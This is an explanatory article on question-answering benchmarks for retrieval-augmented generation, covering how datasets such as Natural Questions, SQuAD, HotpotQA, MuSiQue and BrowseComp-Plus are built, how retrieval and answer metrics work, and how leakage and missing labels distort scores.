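# Question-answering benchmarks for retrieval-augmented generation: how they are built and how far their results generalise

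## What is a question-answering benchmark for retrieval-augmented generation, and what does a score on it measure?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches documents and gives them to a language model, a system trained to write text, before the model answers a question. This is useful because a model's knowledge stops when its training ends, so it has no access to yesterday's news or a company's private files. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in a review of the field titled *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, describe it as the default way to adapt a model to knowledge outside its parameters, the numbers set during training.

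Researchers mostly test retrieval-augmented generation systems on question-answering benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers and usually the text that contains each answer. The main score is typically the percentage of questions the system answers correctly. That percentage is hard to interpret on its own because retrieval and generation can fail separately, and because the model may be able to answer without the retrieved text.

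### One question through the system

*Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) compares two methods of search using the query "how many senators per state in the us", which comes from Natural Questions, a public dataset of Google searches.

The system needs a corpus, the collection of documents that it may search. Before the system takes any questions, its builder cuts the corpus into passages, also called chunks, which the system indexes and retrieves as units. Lee and colleagues cut a December 2018 snapshot of English Wikipedia into just over 13 million passages of at most 288 word pieces each. Lewis and colleagues cut a Wikipedia dump from the same month into 21 million 100-word passages.

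Given a question, a retriever scores the passages against it and returns the k best, the "top-k". Lee and colleagues set k to 5. Sparse retrievers, of which BM25 is the standard example, score a passage by the words it shares with the question and give rare words more weight. Dense retrievers turn the question and each passage into vectors (lists of numbers) and take their inner product, so a passage can match without sharing any words with the question.

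Finally, a generator produces the answer from the question and the retrieved passages. In 2019 the generator usually copied a span of text from a passage. Today it is a large language model that receives the passages in its prompt and writes a free-form answer.

With BM25 as the retriever, Lee and colleagues' system answered "56" from a passage about the constitution of Georgia, which caps that state's senate at 56 members. With their own trained dense retriever, it correctly answered "two" from a passage about the United States Senate. The answering component had the same design in both runs.

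Newer systems add steps to this basic process. Some rewrite the query, or reorder the results before passing them to the generator. In what Tang and colleagues call agentic RAG, the model decides when to search again and when to stop.

### The benchmark item and its corpus

Each item in a benchmark consists of a question, one or more reference answers and, usually, a reference context, which is the passage or document labelled as containing the answer. *Can LLMs Be Trusted for Evaluating RAG Systems?* (Brehme, Ströhle and Breu, 2025), which found 87 datasets used for testing RAG, gives a minimal example. The question is "What is the capital of Switzerland?", the context is a sentence naming Bern as the capital, and the answer is "Bern".

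A single-hop question can be answered from one passage, while a multi-hop question needs facts from several. One question in *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) asks for the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the album "Apple" came out. One Wikipedia paragraph identifies him as Andrew Wood, and another connects him with the band Malfunkshun.

Some benchmarks come with their own corpus. *MIRAGE* (Park, Moon and colleagues, 2025) supplies 7,560 questions and a pool of 37,800 chunks, selected from the 16.5 million in a full Wikipedia dump. The small pool reduces the computation needed for testing, but it also contains far fewer chunks that a retriever could wrongly select. Other benchmarks supply only questions and answers, and researchers choose which corpus to search. Two published scores on the same questions are therefore not comparable if the researchers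 used different corpora or divided the same corpus into chunks differently.

"Open" has two meanings in this literature. In an "open-domain" task, the question may concern any subject, and the system is not told which document holds the answer. "Open" can also mean that anyone may download the dataset. Publishing a dataset lets researchers compare results, but the questions and their source documents may also end up in the training data of the models under test.

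Many of the standard open-domain sets began as reading comprehension tests. *SQuAD*, a 2016 Stanford dataset, supplied a Wikipedia paragraph with each question and required the system to find the answer in it. In *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017) kept the questions but withheld the paragraphs, so their system had to search 5,075,182 Wikipedia articles. Lee and colleagues similarly converted five datasets, keeping only the questions and answer strings and discarding the evidence documents. Lewis and colleagues then ran their RAG models on four of those five. Reuse of existing datasets continues, and according to Tang and colleagues, researchers evaluate agentic systems almost exclusively on six public datasets, including Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

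### Four test conditions

The same questions can test quite different abilities, depending on what text the generator receives.

In the closed-book condition, the model receives only the question. The term goes back to *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), which trained models to answer without documents to measure how much knowledge they had stored. Closed-book accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right in this condition. High closed-book accuracy is a sign of knowledge leakage, which means the model can use its memory to answer questions meant to test retrieval.

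In the gold-context condition, the generator receives only the reference context. Because search cannot fail, a wrong answer points to poor reading, a faulty label or an overly strict marking rule. The model may still answer correctly from memory, so a right answer is weaker evidence about how well it reads.

The distractor condition places the reference context among passages that resemble it but do not answer the question. Yang and colleagues shuffle the two paragraphs used to write each HotpotQA question with eight others that a word-matching search returned for that question. The answer is always present, and the generator has to pick it out.

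Full-corpus search is the condition closest to real use. The system has to find the evidence itself, and any part of the system can cause a failure. Yang and colleagues used separate test questions for this condition because their distractor files would otherwise have disclosed the right paragraphs.

Comparisons between conditions tell a researcher more than any single score. The gap between closed-book and gold-context accuracy is the room that a benchmark leaves for retrieval to help, and where it is small the benchmark can hardly distinguish a good retriever from a bad one. Park and colleagues go down to individual items. They define noise vulnerability as the share of items that a model answers correctly from the reference context alone but incorrectly once irrelevant chunks surround it:

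$$\text{noise vulnerability} = \frac{|\{\text{right with gold context, wrong with gold context plus noise}\}|}{|\{\text{all items}\}|}$$

In one of their examples, the reference context says a cartoon premiered on 19 January 2018, but a second chunk gives a run beginning on 15 January, and the model that saw both repeated the second date, which was wrong. A retrieved document can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. When asked what the Australian resort of Torquay would be called had it kept its original name, a model correctly answered "Spring Creek" from memory, then switched to "Puebla" after receiving a passage that contained both names.

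Chen and colleagues showed in 2017 how much a score can depend on the text a system has to search. Their system gave an exactly matching answer to 69.5% of SQuAD's development questions when it had the right paragraph, 49.4% when it had the right article, and 27.1% when it had to search all of Wikipedia. Part of the drop came from the questions, which annotators wrote while looking at a particular paragraph and which can be ambiguous without it. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) reported a similar drop for one model on HotpotQA, from 67.08 in the distractor setting to 38.06 in open search, on the word-overlap measure defined below.

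Those systems are long obsolete, but the gap persists in newer ones. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) compared two set-ups on 50 multi-hop questions with three current models. One gave the model every article containing evidence, plus 20 distractors, and the other made it search 609 articles. All three models did better with the guaranteed evidence at every setting up to 100 retrieved passages. As the paper acknowledges, the two set-ups drew on different pools of documents, so the gap does not cleanly measure how well models use long inputs compared with search results.

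The choice of condition also affects whether a test can distinguish between retrievers. *AB-RAG* (2026) found that in a distractor setting an extra reranking step barely changed the share of reference passages among the top five results (87.5% against 88.2%), because almost any method retrieves nearly everything from such a small set. Differences between retrievers appeared only when the questions shared a pool of several thousand passages.

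### Measures of retrieval and of answers

Hit@k is the share of questions whose reference context is among the first k results. For N questions,

$$\text{Hit@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{reference context of question } i \text{ is in the top } k]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if true and 0 if false. Recall@k is the fraction of a question's reference passages that the top k contains, averaged over questions. The two are equal when each question has one reference context. They can part ways on multi-hop questions, where a system may find one of two necessary paragraphs.

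Papers do not always use these names in the same way. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Gan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for ordinary classification accuracy under the heading "Accuracy/Hit@K". That formula also counts every irrelevant passage left unretrieved as correct. With one relevant passage in a million, a retriever that returned five wrong ones would score over 99.999% by that formula and zero by Hit@5.

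Chen and colleagues used a third variant, counting a hit whenever the answer string appeared anywhere in the top five pages. This needs no labelled context, but it can count passages that don't support the answer. Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about the number of districts in Alabama, where the answer is "seven". A passage listing Alabama as one of seven states that tax food at the full rate contains the string but is no evidence for the answer.

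For short answers the usual measures come from *SQuAD* (2016). Exact match gives 1 if the system's answer is identical to any reference answer after normalisation and 0 otherwise. Normalisation removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and most scripts also convert to lower case. Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. It treats the two answers as bags of words and combines precision P (the share of the system's words that are in the reference) with recall R (the share of the reference's words that are in the system's answer):

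$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Where a question has several reference answers, the best match counts, and the benchmark score is the average over questions. In *SQuAD*, two people answered the same question with "movement of the monsoon trough" and "monsoon trough". If the first is the reference and a system returns the second, exact match is 0. Scoring ignores "the", so the answer contains two of the reference's four words, which gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of about 0.67. Mismatches like this largely explain why human annotators, scored against one another, reached only 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1. Neither measure suits answers of a paragraph or more, which evaluators mark against lists of required facts, called nuggets, or with another language model as judge.

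### Five invented questions

The table shows two made-up systems on five questions. The Hallam ferry is also made up and stands for any fact too obscure for a model to have memorised. "Rank" is the position the retriever gave the reference context.

| Question | Reference answer | A: rank | A: answer | B: rank | B: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which metal has the symbol W? | tungsten | 41 | tungsten | 1 | tungsten |
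| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | George Eliot | 12 | George Eliot | 2 | George Eliot |
| In which year did the Berlin Wall fall? | 1989 | 1 | 1989 | 1 | 1961 |
| Which river runs through Budapest? | the Danube | 9 | the Danube | 3 | the Danube River |
| When did the Hallam ferry last cross? | 1962 | 30 | 1958 | 1 | 1908 |

With k = 3, system A has a Hit@3 of 1/5, or 20%, and an exact match of 4/5, or 80%. System B has a Hit@3 of 100% and an exact match of 40%. Its F1 is 53% because the answer "Danube River" earns 0.67. A human marker would probably give system B 60%.

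A's retriever is nearly useless, but its generator answers questions about famous facts from memory. It guesses on the ferry question, where memory doesn't help. B retrieves every passage it needs but misreads two of them, answering with the year the wall went up and the year the ferry opened. Exact match favours A, but A would do badly on a corpus of private documents, where none of the questions can be answered from memory. Combining B's retriever with A's generator would work better. A closed-book run of A would have shown its reliance on memory, and a gold-context run of B would have shown that its generator misreads passages.

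A system can answer correctly without retrieving the answer, and it can retrieve the answer but still respond incorrectly. Lewis and colleagues reported in 2020 that, on Natural Questions, their system was right 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved documents contained the answer. Memory has become a larger concern since then because, as Tang and colleagues point out, the Wikipedia dumps behind the common benchmarks are older than the models now being tested. The 2017 system of Chen and colleagues had the answer somewhere in its top five pages for 77.8% of SQuAD questions but returned it for 27.1%. Tang and colleagues want retrieval credited with a correct answer only when it is shown that the model could not answer without the evidence and that the evidence changed its answer.

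### The items and what lies beyond them

A benchmark score raises two separate questions. The first is whether it measures retrieval and reading on the benchmark's own items, which depends on leakage, the correctness of the reference answers and contexts, and the marking rule. The second is generality, or how far a finding holds for other questions, documents and systems. A benchmark could measure performance on its own items perfectly and still be a poor guide to searching hospital records. Getting the same finding on several benchmarks does not establish generality, since it may recur only because models have memorised the answers to all of them.

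Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy for AI benchmarks in general, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is performance on all the potential questions similar to those in the set, and estimates of it have wider margins of error because the benchmark is only one possible sample. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Even generalized accuracy covers only similar questions, so results on Wikipedia trivia extend only to more Wikipedia trivia, and a claim about contracts or medical notes needs different evidence.

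## Where do the questions come from?

How well a benchmark score generalises to other questions depends partly on who wrote the benchmark's questions and what they could see when writing them. An annotator who writes a question about a paragraph knows the answer and how the paragraph words it, while someone typing a query into a search engine knows neither the answer nor the wording of the page that contains it. These circumstances affect how many words a question shares with its reference context, how famous its subject is, whether it has an answer, and whether anyone would actually ask it.

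### One invented fact, four ways to ask for it

The made-up Hallam ferry example from earlier can show the difference. Suppose an encyclopedia article contains the sentence "The Hallam ferry made its last crossing in 1962, a year after the road bridge opened", and a second article mentions that the novelist Edith Corran's father ran the ferry. The four questions below are also invented, and the answer to each is 1962.

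| Method | Invented question |
|---|---|
| Query from a search log | when did the old hallam ferry stop running |
| Annotator looking at the passage | In what year did the ferry make its last crossing? |
| Two single-hop questions joined | When did the ferry run by Edith Corran's father last cross? |
| Written backwards from the answer | A novelist's father ran a river service that closed the year after a bridge opened. When did it close? |

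The search query names the ferry, but "stop running" has no match in the passage, so a retriever that counts shared words can match only the name. The annotator's question repeats "last crossing" but doesn't say which ferry it means, so it is easy to answer with the passage on the screen and impossible to answer from a corpus with hundreds of ferries. The joined question requires the system to find the Corran article first. The backwards question contains no name to search for, and another novelist's father may also fit it.

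### Queries from search logs: Natural Questions and MS MARCO

Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues built *Natural Questions* from queries of eight words or more that several people had sent to Google within a short period. They kept queries that fitted one of five grammatical patterns, such as "who", "when" or "where" followed by certain verbs. This removed most queries that were not questions, along with questions beginning "how to". They then ran each remaining query through Google and kept it only if a Wikipedia page appeared in the top five results.

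About 50 annotators worked through these pairs of question and page, taking 80 seconds per pair on average. An annotator first judged from the question alone whether it was a clear request for a fact, and 14% of the questions were not. Next the annotator looked on the Wikipedia page for a "long answer", the first paragraph, table or list with enough information to answer the question. For 37% of the questions the page had none. Finally the annotator marked a "short answer" inside the long one, if possible. This gave 35% of the questions a short answer of one or more names, dates or similar items, and 1% a yes or no. The other 13%, such as "why does queen elizabeth sign her name elizabeth r", had only a long answer. The release has 307,373 training questions and 7,830 development questions, and Google holds back another 7,842 for testing.

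In this original task, the system receives the Wikipedia page, so it does not have to search. Lee and colleagues made the open version, usually called NQ-open, by discarding the pages and keeping only questions with a short answer of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words). That left 79,168 questions for training, 8,757 for development and 3,610 for testing. The training and development questions together are about 29% of Google's training set. The test questions come from Google's development set, because Google's test set is hidden.

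The people who typed these queries wanted the information, so the passages that answer them did not influence the wording. The selection afterwards is much less natural. Every question in NQ-open is one for which Google found a Wikipedia page and an annotator found a short answer on it. A system therefore gets no credit for recognising that the corpus lacks an answer, although the supplied page had no answer for more than a third of the original questions. Requiring several people to have asked the same question also favours well-known subjects. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced the PopQA dataset, found that popular entities often dominate the questions.

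NQ-open is also lenient when a question has several answers. As *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* explains, a system can answer "Who are the members of the Beatles?" correctly by naming any one member. A stricter variant, close to Google's official procedure, requires all four.

Microsoft's counterpart, *MS MARCO* (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016), is larger and messier. It contains 1,010,916 questions from Bing's search logs, with a trained classifier used to remove queries that were not questions. There was no minimum length, so the set includes fragments such as "tablespoon in cup". Bing's retrieval system supplied about ten web passages for each question. Human editors wrote an answer from those passages alone and marked the ones they had used. If no passage held the answer, the editors labelled the question unanswerable and it stayed in the dataset. For some questions,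 a second editor rewrote the answer as a full sentence, turning "16" into "There are 16 tablespoons in a cup."

The search corpus of MS MARCO contains 8,841,823 passages, each of which Bing returned for some question in the set, so the corpus is very different from the web at large. The editors did not have to mark every useful passage, so a retriever may lose points for returning a good one that nobody labelled.

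Both datasets depend on a commercial search engine for their answers. Lee and colleagues describe this as a moderate bias towards the search engine's results. If the engine ranked the right page too low, no annotator saw it, and the question was either dropped or marked unanswerable.

### Questions written from a passage: SQuAD

*SQuAD* began with documents, sampling 536 articles at random from the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles with the highest PageRank, a score based on the links leading to a page. Dropping paragraphs shorter than 500 characters left 23,215. Crowdworkers in the United States and Canada spent about four minutes on each paragraph, writing up to five questions and highlighting the answer to each in the text. The interface reminded them to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting. The workers produced 107,785 questions.

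Every question in the set therefore has an answer in a known paragraph about a fairly prominent subject. The questions also tend to share vocabulary with that paragraph. The precautions had some effect, since the team checked 192 questions by hand and all of them differed from the answer sentence in wording or grammar. But the differences can be slight. The question "What Shakespeare scholar is currently on the faculty?" is paired with a sentence that lists "current faculty", including "Shakespeare scholar David Bevington". Lee and colleagues call the overlap artificially large, because someone who had never seen the sentence would be unlikely to choose so many of the same words.

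That question also doesn't name the university it is about. The worker didn't need to name it, because the paragraph was on the screen. *GermanQuAD and GermanDPR* (2021), which describes a German dataset of the same type, calls questions like this incomplete and gives "What year did Albert die?" as an example. "When did Israel join the OECD?" is self-sufficient, because a reader can look it up without knowing what the questioner was reading. The German team taught its annotators to sort SQuAD questions into these two classes before writing their own, and asked them to use synonyms and different sentence structures. Instructions can therefore address incomplete questions, but nobody gave SQuAD's crowdworkers a reason to avoid them, because SQuAD always supplied the paragraph.

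SQuAD's questions also cover few documents, with about 200 questions per article. A retriever trained on them can learn which articles tend to contain the answers, but this doesn't help on the test set, which uses different articles. In 2019, Lee and colleagues found that their learned retriever scored 26.5% exact match on development questions held out from the training articles and 20.2% on the test questions, while BM25, which has no training, rose from 28.1% to 33.2%. They advised researchers to stop using SQuAD to train and test open-domain systems that learn to retrieve.

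### Questions written from two linked paragraphs: HotpotQA

Most SQuAD questions can be answered from a single sentence of the paragraph. Yang and colleagues wanted questions that required two documents, but found in pilot studies that workers could rarely think of a sensible one when given an arbitrary set of paragraphs. They therefore identified related paragraphs through Wikipedia's hyperlinks, extracting every link in the first paragraph of every article in an October 2017 dump. If the paragraph on Radiohead links to Thom Yorke, a worker can ask when the singer of Radiohead was born. Yorke is then the "bridge entity" that connects the two paragraphs.

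Some links made poor pairs. Pages about countries are linked from almost everywhere and often have little in common with the linking pages, and workers struggled with technical subjects such as the IPv4 protocol. The team therefore took 591 categories from lists of popular Wikipedia pages, tried out sample pairs from each and kept the categories that usually allowed a two-step question. About three quarters of the paragraph pairs came from such links. For the rest, workers compared two members of one of 42 hand-picked lists, such as the highest mountains on Earth ("Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?"). The workers also marked the sentences that supported each answer and had to write out the full names of people and things, so most HotpotQA questions make sense without their paragraphs.

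A comparison question contains the titles of both articles it needs, which makes them much easier to find. When Yang and colleagues made their 2018 baseline search all Wikipedia introductions instead of giving it ten paragraphs, its F1 fell from 59 to 30 on bridge questions, but only from 55 to 51 on comparison questions. Much better systems have since replaced that baseline, but having both titles still helps any retriever, so a dataset's mix of the two types affects how hard its retrieval looks.

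HotpotQA has 112,779 questions. Yang and colleagues first set aside 18,089 mostly single-hop questions, then removed another 56,814 that a model of the time could answer with confidence. They drew the development set and the two test sets, with 7,405 questions each, from the remainder. A HotpotQA score therefore measures performance on questions that were difficult for a 2018 model. This kind of filtering can also favour faulty questions, because models get those wrong too. In a sample of 100 development and test questions, Yang and colleagues judged 2% unanswerable and 6% answerable from a single paragraph.

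### Questions composed from single-hop questions: MuSiQue

Later work put the share of shortcuts much higher. One HotpotQA question asks which satirical novel made the writer of *Armageddon in Retrospect* famous. A model is meant to identify Kurt Vonnegut and then look up his novel, but it can skip the first step because only one person in the supplied paragraphs is best known for a satirical novel. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) use this example to argue for building multi-hop questions out of existing single-hop ones.

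Suppose a model answers each single-hop question correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then gets through all *k* steps of a multi-hop question with probability at most *p*<sup>k</sup>. The model may also be able to take a shortcut and answer the last step without the earlier ones, with a probability *r* that doesn't depend on the length of the chain. With *p* = 0.9 and four steps, working through every step succeeds at most 66% of the time, so a shortcut with *r* = 0.7 would be the better strategy. A good dataset therefore needs *r* to be smaller than *p*<sup>k</sup>.

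Trivedi and colleagues took their questions from five English datasets based on Wikipedia, including SQuAD and Natural Questions. They first discarded any question that none of five trained models answered even partly correctly, reasoning that many of these were annotation errors. HotpotQA's filter did the opposite, keeping questions that a model could not answer. Trivedi and colleagues could then join two questions if the answer to the first was a named entity that appeared in the second. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

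The filters against shortcuts came next. For a strong model *M*, a set of paragraphs *C* and a chain of single-hop questions *q* with answers *a*, the condition is

$$\forall (q_j, q_i): \; M(q_i^{m_j}; C) \neq a_i \quad \text{and} \quad \forall q_i: \; M(q_i; \varnothing) \neq a_i$$

The first half requires that, whenever one question depends on the answer to another, the model fail on the dependent question when that answer is masked, as in "Who succeeded ____?", even with the paragraphs available. The second half requires that the model fail on each question when it has no paragraphs, which excludes facts the model remembers. To apply the first test, the team gave Longformer models, language models of the time designed for long texts, the masked question with the right paragraph and nine distractors. Of the candidate second questions, 26.5% passed. The team applied the no-paragraph test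 only to the first question of each pair, and 74.5% of those passed.

The surviving pairs could be chained into questions of two to four hops. Seventeen crowdworkers, chosen from 100 in a trial round, checked that the linked names referred to the same thing and phrased each chain as one question. Every question comes with 20 paragraphs, including distractors that answer other single-hop questions and so can't be recognised by their style. The set has 24,814 questions, and a second version pairs each with an unanswerable copy, made by removing the paragraphs that contain one of the intermediate answers.

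The filters reduced shortcuts but did not eliminate them. When the team repeated the masking test with models trained on the finished data, 79.0% of the second questions passed, so about a fifth could still be answered without the previous step. The questions were also tested only against the models used in the filters. Current language models have memorised far more of Wikipedia than a 2021 Longformer had, so many questions that passed the no-paragraph test then would probably fail it now.

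This control makes the phrasing artificial. "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" tests chaining, but it is hard to imagine a person needing to ask it. One four-hop question asks when the people who captured Malakoff came to the region that contains Philipsburg. Researchers still rely on the set. *ConRAG* (2026), for example, tests on its 2,417 validation questions, about half of them two-hop. Since the set's parts come from SQuAD and Natural Questions, good results on all three are also less independent than they appear.

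### Questions filled into templates: 2WikiMultihopQA and PopQA

Templates almost entirely replace the question writer. In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used them to generate the 192,606 questions of 2WikiMultihopQA from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. For example, one triple names Summit Entertainment as the distributor of *La La Land*, and another names Bernd Eichinger as the founder of Summit Entertainment. A program links the two and fills in a template to produce "Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film?"

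The wording of the set's 86,979 "compositional" questions shows both steps in this way. For the 7,478 "inference" questions, the program applies one of 28 logical rules, such as that a father's father is a paternal grandfather. The wording of "Who is the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter?" doesn't show that the system has to find the 6th Earl first. The remaining questions compare two things directly or compare something connected with them, such as the birth dates of two films' directors. The comparison templates came from HotpotQA's comparison questions, with the names removed.

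To check that Wikipedia supports the answer, the program accepts a triple only if its object appears in the text of the subject's article. An article can name the object without stating the relation, which Ho and colleagues found in eight of a sample of 100 items. For linked questions, the first article must also not contain the final answer, so that the question can't be answered from that article alone.

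Even so, a model designed to answer from one paragraph solved 154,878 of the questions, about 80%. Ho and colleagues put all of these into the training data and drew the development and test sets, of 12,576 questions each, from the rest. They say the dataset ensures multi-hop reasoning, but this claim fits the filtered test questions better than the method used to generate them. Templates produce regular patterns that a model can learn, and 31.2% of the questions have a yes or no answer.

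PopQA uses templates for a different purpose, to control how famous the subjects are. *When Not to Trust Language Models* draws triples for 16 relations from Wikidata and turns them into questions with one template per relation, such as "Who was the director of [subj]?" or "What is [subj]'s occupation?" Random sampling would have given almost nothing but obscure subjects, so the team made a triple more likely to be selected if its subject's name was more frequent in a large sample of web text, and stopped at 2,000 triples per relation. They also recorded the monthly views of each subject's Wikipedia page. Researchers can therefore sort the roughly 14,000 questions by popularity, which they can't easily do with search queries.

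A bare name in a template can be ambiguous. "In what country is Pierre?" refers to the city in South Dakota, and "What genre is Unknown?" refers to a fantasy magazine. The model answered "Who was the director of Black?" correctly from memory, but changed its answer to Noel Black when the retriever returned an article about that director. Some of the retrieval failures measured on PopQA are therefore caused by ambiguous questions. Some templates also make the answer easier to guess, because few colours or countries are plausible and a person's name often suggests their nationality.

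### Questions from quiz sites: TriviaQA

Large numbers of quiz questions already exist with answers. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) collected 95,000 written by trivia enthusiasts and separately gathered about six documents per question, giving more than 650,000 triples of question, answer and evidence document. Because the questions were not written from those documents, they share less vocabulary with them than SQuAD's questions do with their paragraphs. However, a document can contain the answer string by coincidence. The open version has 11,313 test questions.

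Quiz writers know the answer and want the question to be solvable and entertaining, so they add hints. One question asks what L. Frank Baum called his home in Hollywood (Ozcot), and mentions that he wrote *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. Someone who only wanted to know the name of the house would have no reason to mention the book, but its title gives a word-matching retriever more to match.

The comparison by Lee and colleagues suggests that the best retriever can depend on whether the people writing the questions already know the answers. On three sets of real queries, whose askers did not know the answers, their learned retriever beat BM25 by 6 to 19 points of exact match, including 33.3% to 26.5% on Natural Questions. BM25 did better on TriviaQA (47.1% to 45.0%) and SQuAD (33.2% to 20.2%). A researcher who tested on only one of the five datasets would have picked the wrong retriever for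 some of the others. The cause of the reversal is less certain, because the datasets differ in other ways too. The gap on TriviaQA is also small, and many SQuAD questions come from the same articles. The scores date from 2019, when this retriever represented each passage with 128 numbers. Current retrievers use much longer vectors and lose less detail.

### Questions written backwards to be hard to find: BrowseComp-Plus

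As language models improved, many single-hop questions became too easy to separate good systems from bad ones. In response, the question writers for BrowseComp, a 2025 set of 1,266 questions, started from a fact and wrote a question that leads to it only through a long search. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), a question qualified only if another person could not answer it within ten minutes and if ChatGPT (with and without web access) and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research system had all failed to answer it.

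The questions are hard, but how hard depends on the system being tested, because the writers chose questions that particular systems had failed. Those systems start at a disadvantage against any rival that wasn't used in the selection. The questions also combine many clues that no ordinary user would think of combining. A writer who starts from the answer knows that it satisfies every clue, but can't easily rule out that another answer does too.

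BrowseComp required searching the live web, which changes from day to day, through a search service whose workings are hidden. As *CAFE* (2026) points out, researchers therefore cannot repeat a test under the same conditions. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) replaced the web with a fixed corpus of 100,195 documents for 830 questions. It collected evidence documents automatically, had people verify them, and searched the web for distractors for each question. Because the corpus is guaranteed to contain the evidence, a missing page can no longer explain a failure. The questions remain difficult for small models. In *CAFE*, a model with 7 billion parameters, trained to search, reached an exact match of 7.7%.

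Other researchers have already revised the evidence and the corpus for *RIVO* (2026). A language model split each question into its clues, four doctoral students then rechecked the evidence for a subset of the questions, and the team added 30,206 documents to the corpus. These changes suggest that the original evidence did not always include every step needed to reach the answer.

*CORE* (2026) tests its system on the standard corpus and on two larger alternatives. One pairs 232 BrowseComp questions whose evidence is in Wikipedia with a corpus of 6,083,989 Wikipedia articles. The other pairs BrowseComp-Plus questions with a general web collection of 553,240,576 documents, assembled independently of the benchmark, and keeps a question only if automated and human checks find support there for every step. This collection contains about 5,500 times as many wrong documents as the standard corpus,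 and most of them are ordinary web pages that nobody picked for their resemblance to the answer.

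## How are reference answers and contexts fixed, and how often are they wrong?

Someone has to decide which passage is the reference context for each question and which answer is correct, and both decisions produce errors. In manual audits, about 2% of reference answers were plainly wrong, and a much larger share of questions were too vague to have one right answer. Missing passage labels are even more common. *Completing Missing Annotation* (Ban, Choi and colleagues, 2026) rechecked seven standard test sets and found several times as many unlabelled passages that answered a question as labelled ones.

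### One labelled passage per question

MS MARCO's editors marked useful passages among the ten or so that Bing returned for each question, but they did not have to mark every useful one. Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021) point out in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* that the editors were not asked to pick the best one either. Of the 6,980 development questions in MS MARCO's passage-search task, 94% have a single labelled passage and none has more than four. Scoring treats every unlabelled passage in the corpus as wrong, even if it answers the question. Such a passage is called a false negative, or "hole".

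Arabzadeh and colleagues compared the labelled passages in MS MARCO with the top results of a search system that had by then fallen to 30th place on the leaderboard. For 1,868 questions, the top result was the labelled passage. For the other 5,112, crowdworkers compared the two passages and preferred the system's in 2,996 cases (59%). A system that always ranked the labelled passage first would therefore get a perfect score, even though people would more often prefer the top results of the system in 30th place. In work on another retriever, RocketQA, researchers read highly ranked passages that had no label and judged 70% of them to be correct or highly relevant.

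Labels can also stop working when the corpus changes. Each label is attached to a specific passage, and Brehme, Ströhle and Breu (2026) note in *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in RAG Systems* that it may match nothing in the index if a builder splits the same documents into chunks of a different length.

### How missing labels can reverse a comparison

Suppose two retrievers search for five facts about the invented Hallam ferry, with k = 3. Annotators wrote the questions from an encyclopedia article, so all the labelled passages come from that article. A local newspaper's archive gives the same facts in different words, but its passages have no labels. Retriever A matches words and retriever B matches meaning. The table shows where each retriever ranked the labelled passage and the highest-ranked unlabelled passage containing the answer.

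| Question | A: labelled | A: unlabelled | B: labelled | B: unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did the ferry last cross? | 1 | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| Who ran it? | 2 | 15 | 6 | 1 |
| What did a crossing cost? | 3 | 30 | 9 | 2 |
| Where did it land? | 8 | 12 | 3 | 7 |
| When did the road bridge open? | 14 | 25 | 11 | 1 |

According to the labels, A has a Hit@3 of 60% and B has 40%. If every passage with the answer counts, A stays at 60% and B reaches 100%. In general,

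$$\text{Hit@}k_{\text{true}} = \text{Hit@}k_{\text{labelled}} + U_k$$

where $U_k$ is the share of questions whose top k contains an unlabelled passage with the answer but no labelled one. If $U_k$ were the same for every retriever, missing labels would lower all the scores equally and leave the order alone. Here it is 0 for A and 60% for B, which is more than enough to overturn A's lead of 20 points.

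### Pooling, and what it recovers

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of search evaluations, reduces this problem by pooling. Organisers merge the top results from all submitted systems, and assessors judge each item in the merged pool. In the ferry example, a pool of the top three results from A and B would include the newspaper passages, and B would score higher than A. A third retriever that contributed nothing to the pool could still lose points for good passages that nobody had judged.

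According to Arabzadeh and colleagues, pooling often requires dozens of judgements per question, even when the pool contains only the top three results from each system. *Hard Negatives or False Negatives* (2022) notes that TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track, which used MS MARCO's training data, had only 43 test questions. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (2020) compares results under MS MARCO's sparse labels with results under the track's own pooled labels, and reports general agreement about which systems did well. In a later comparison, the best system on the MS MARCO leaderboard ranked lower under TREC's labels, although some competing systems may have been trained on earlier TREC labels.

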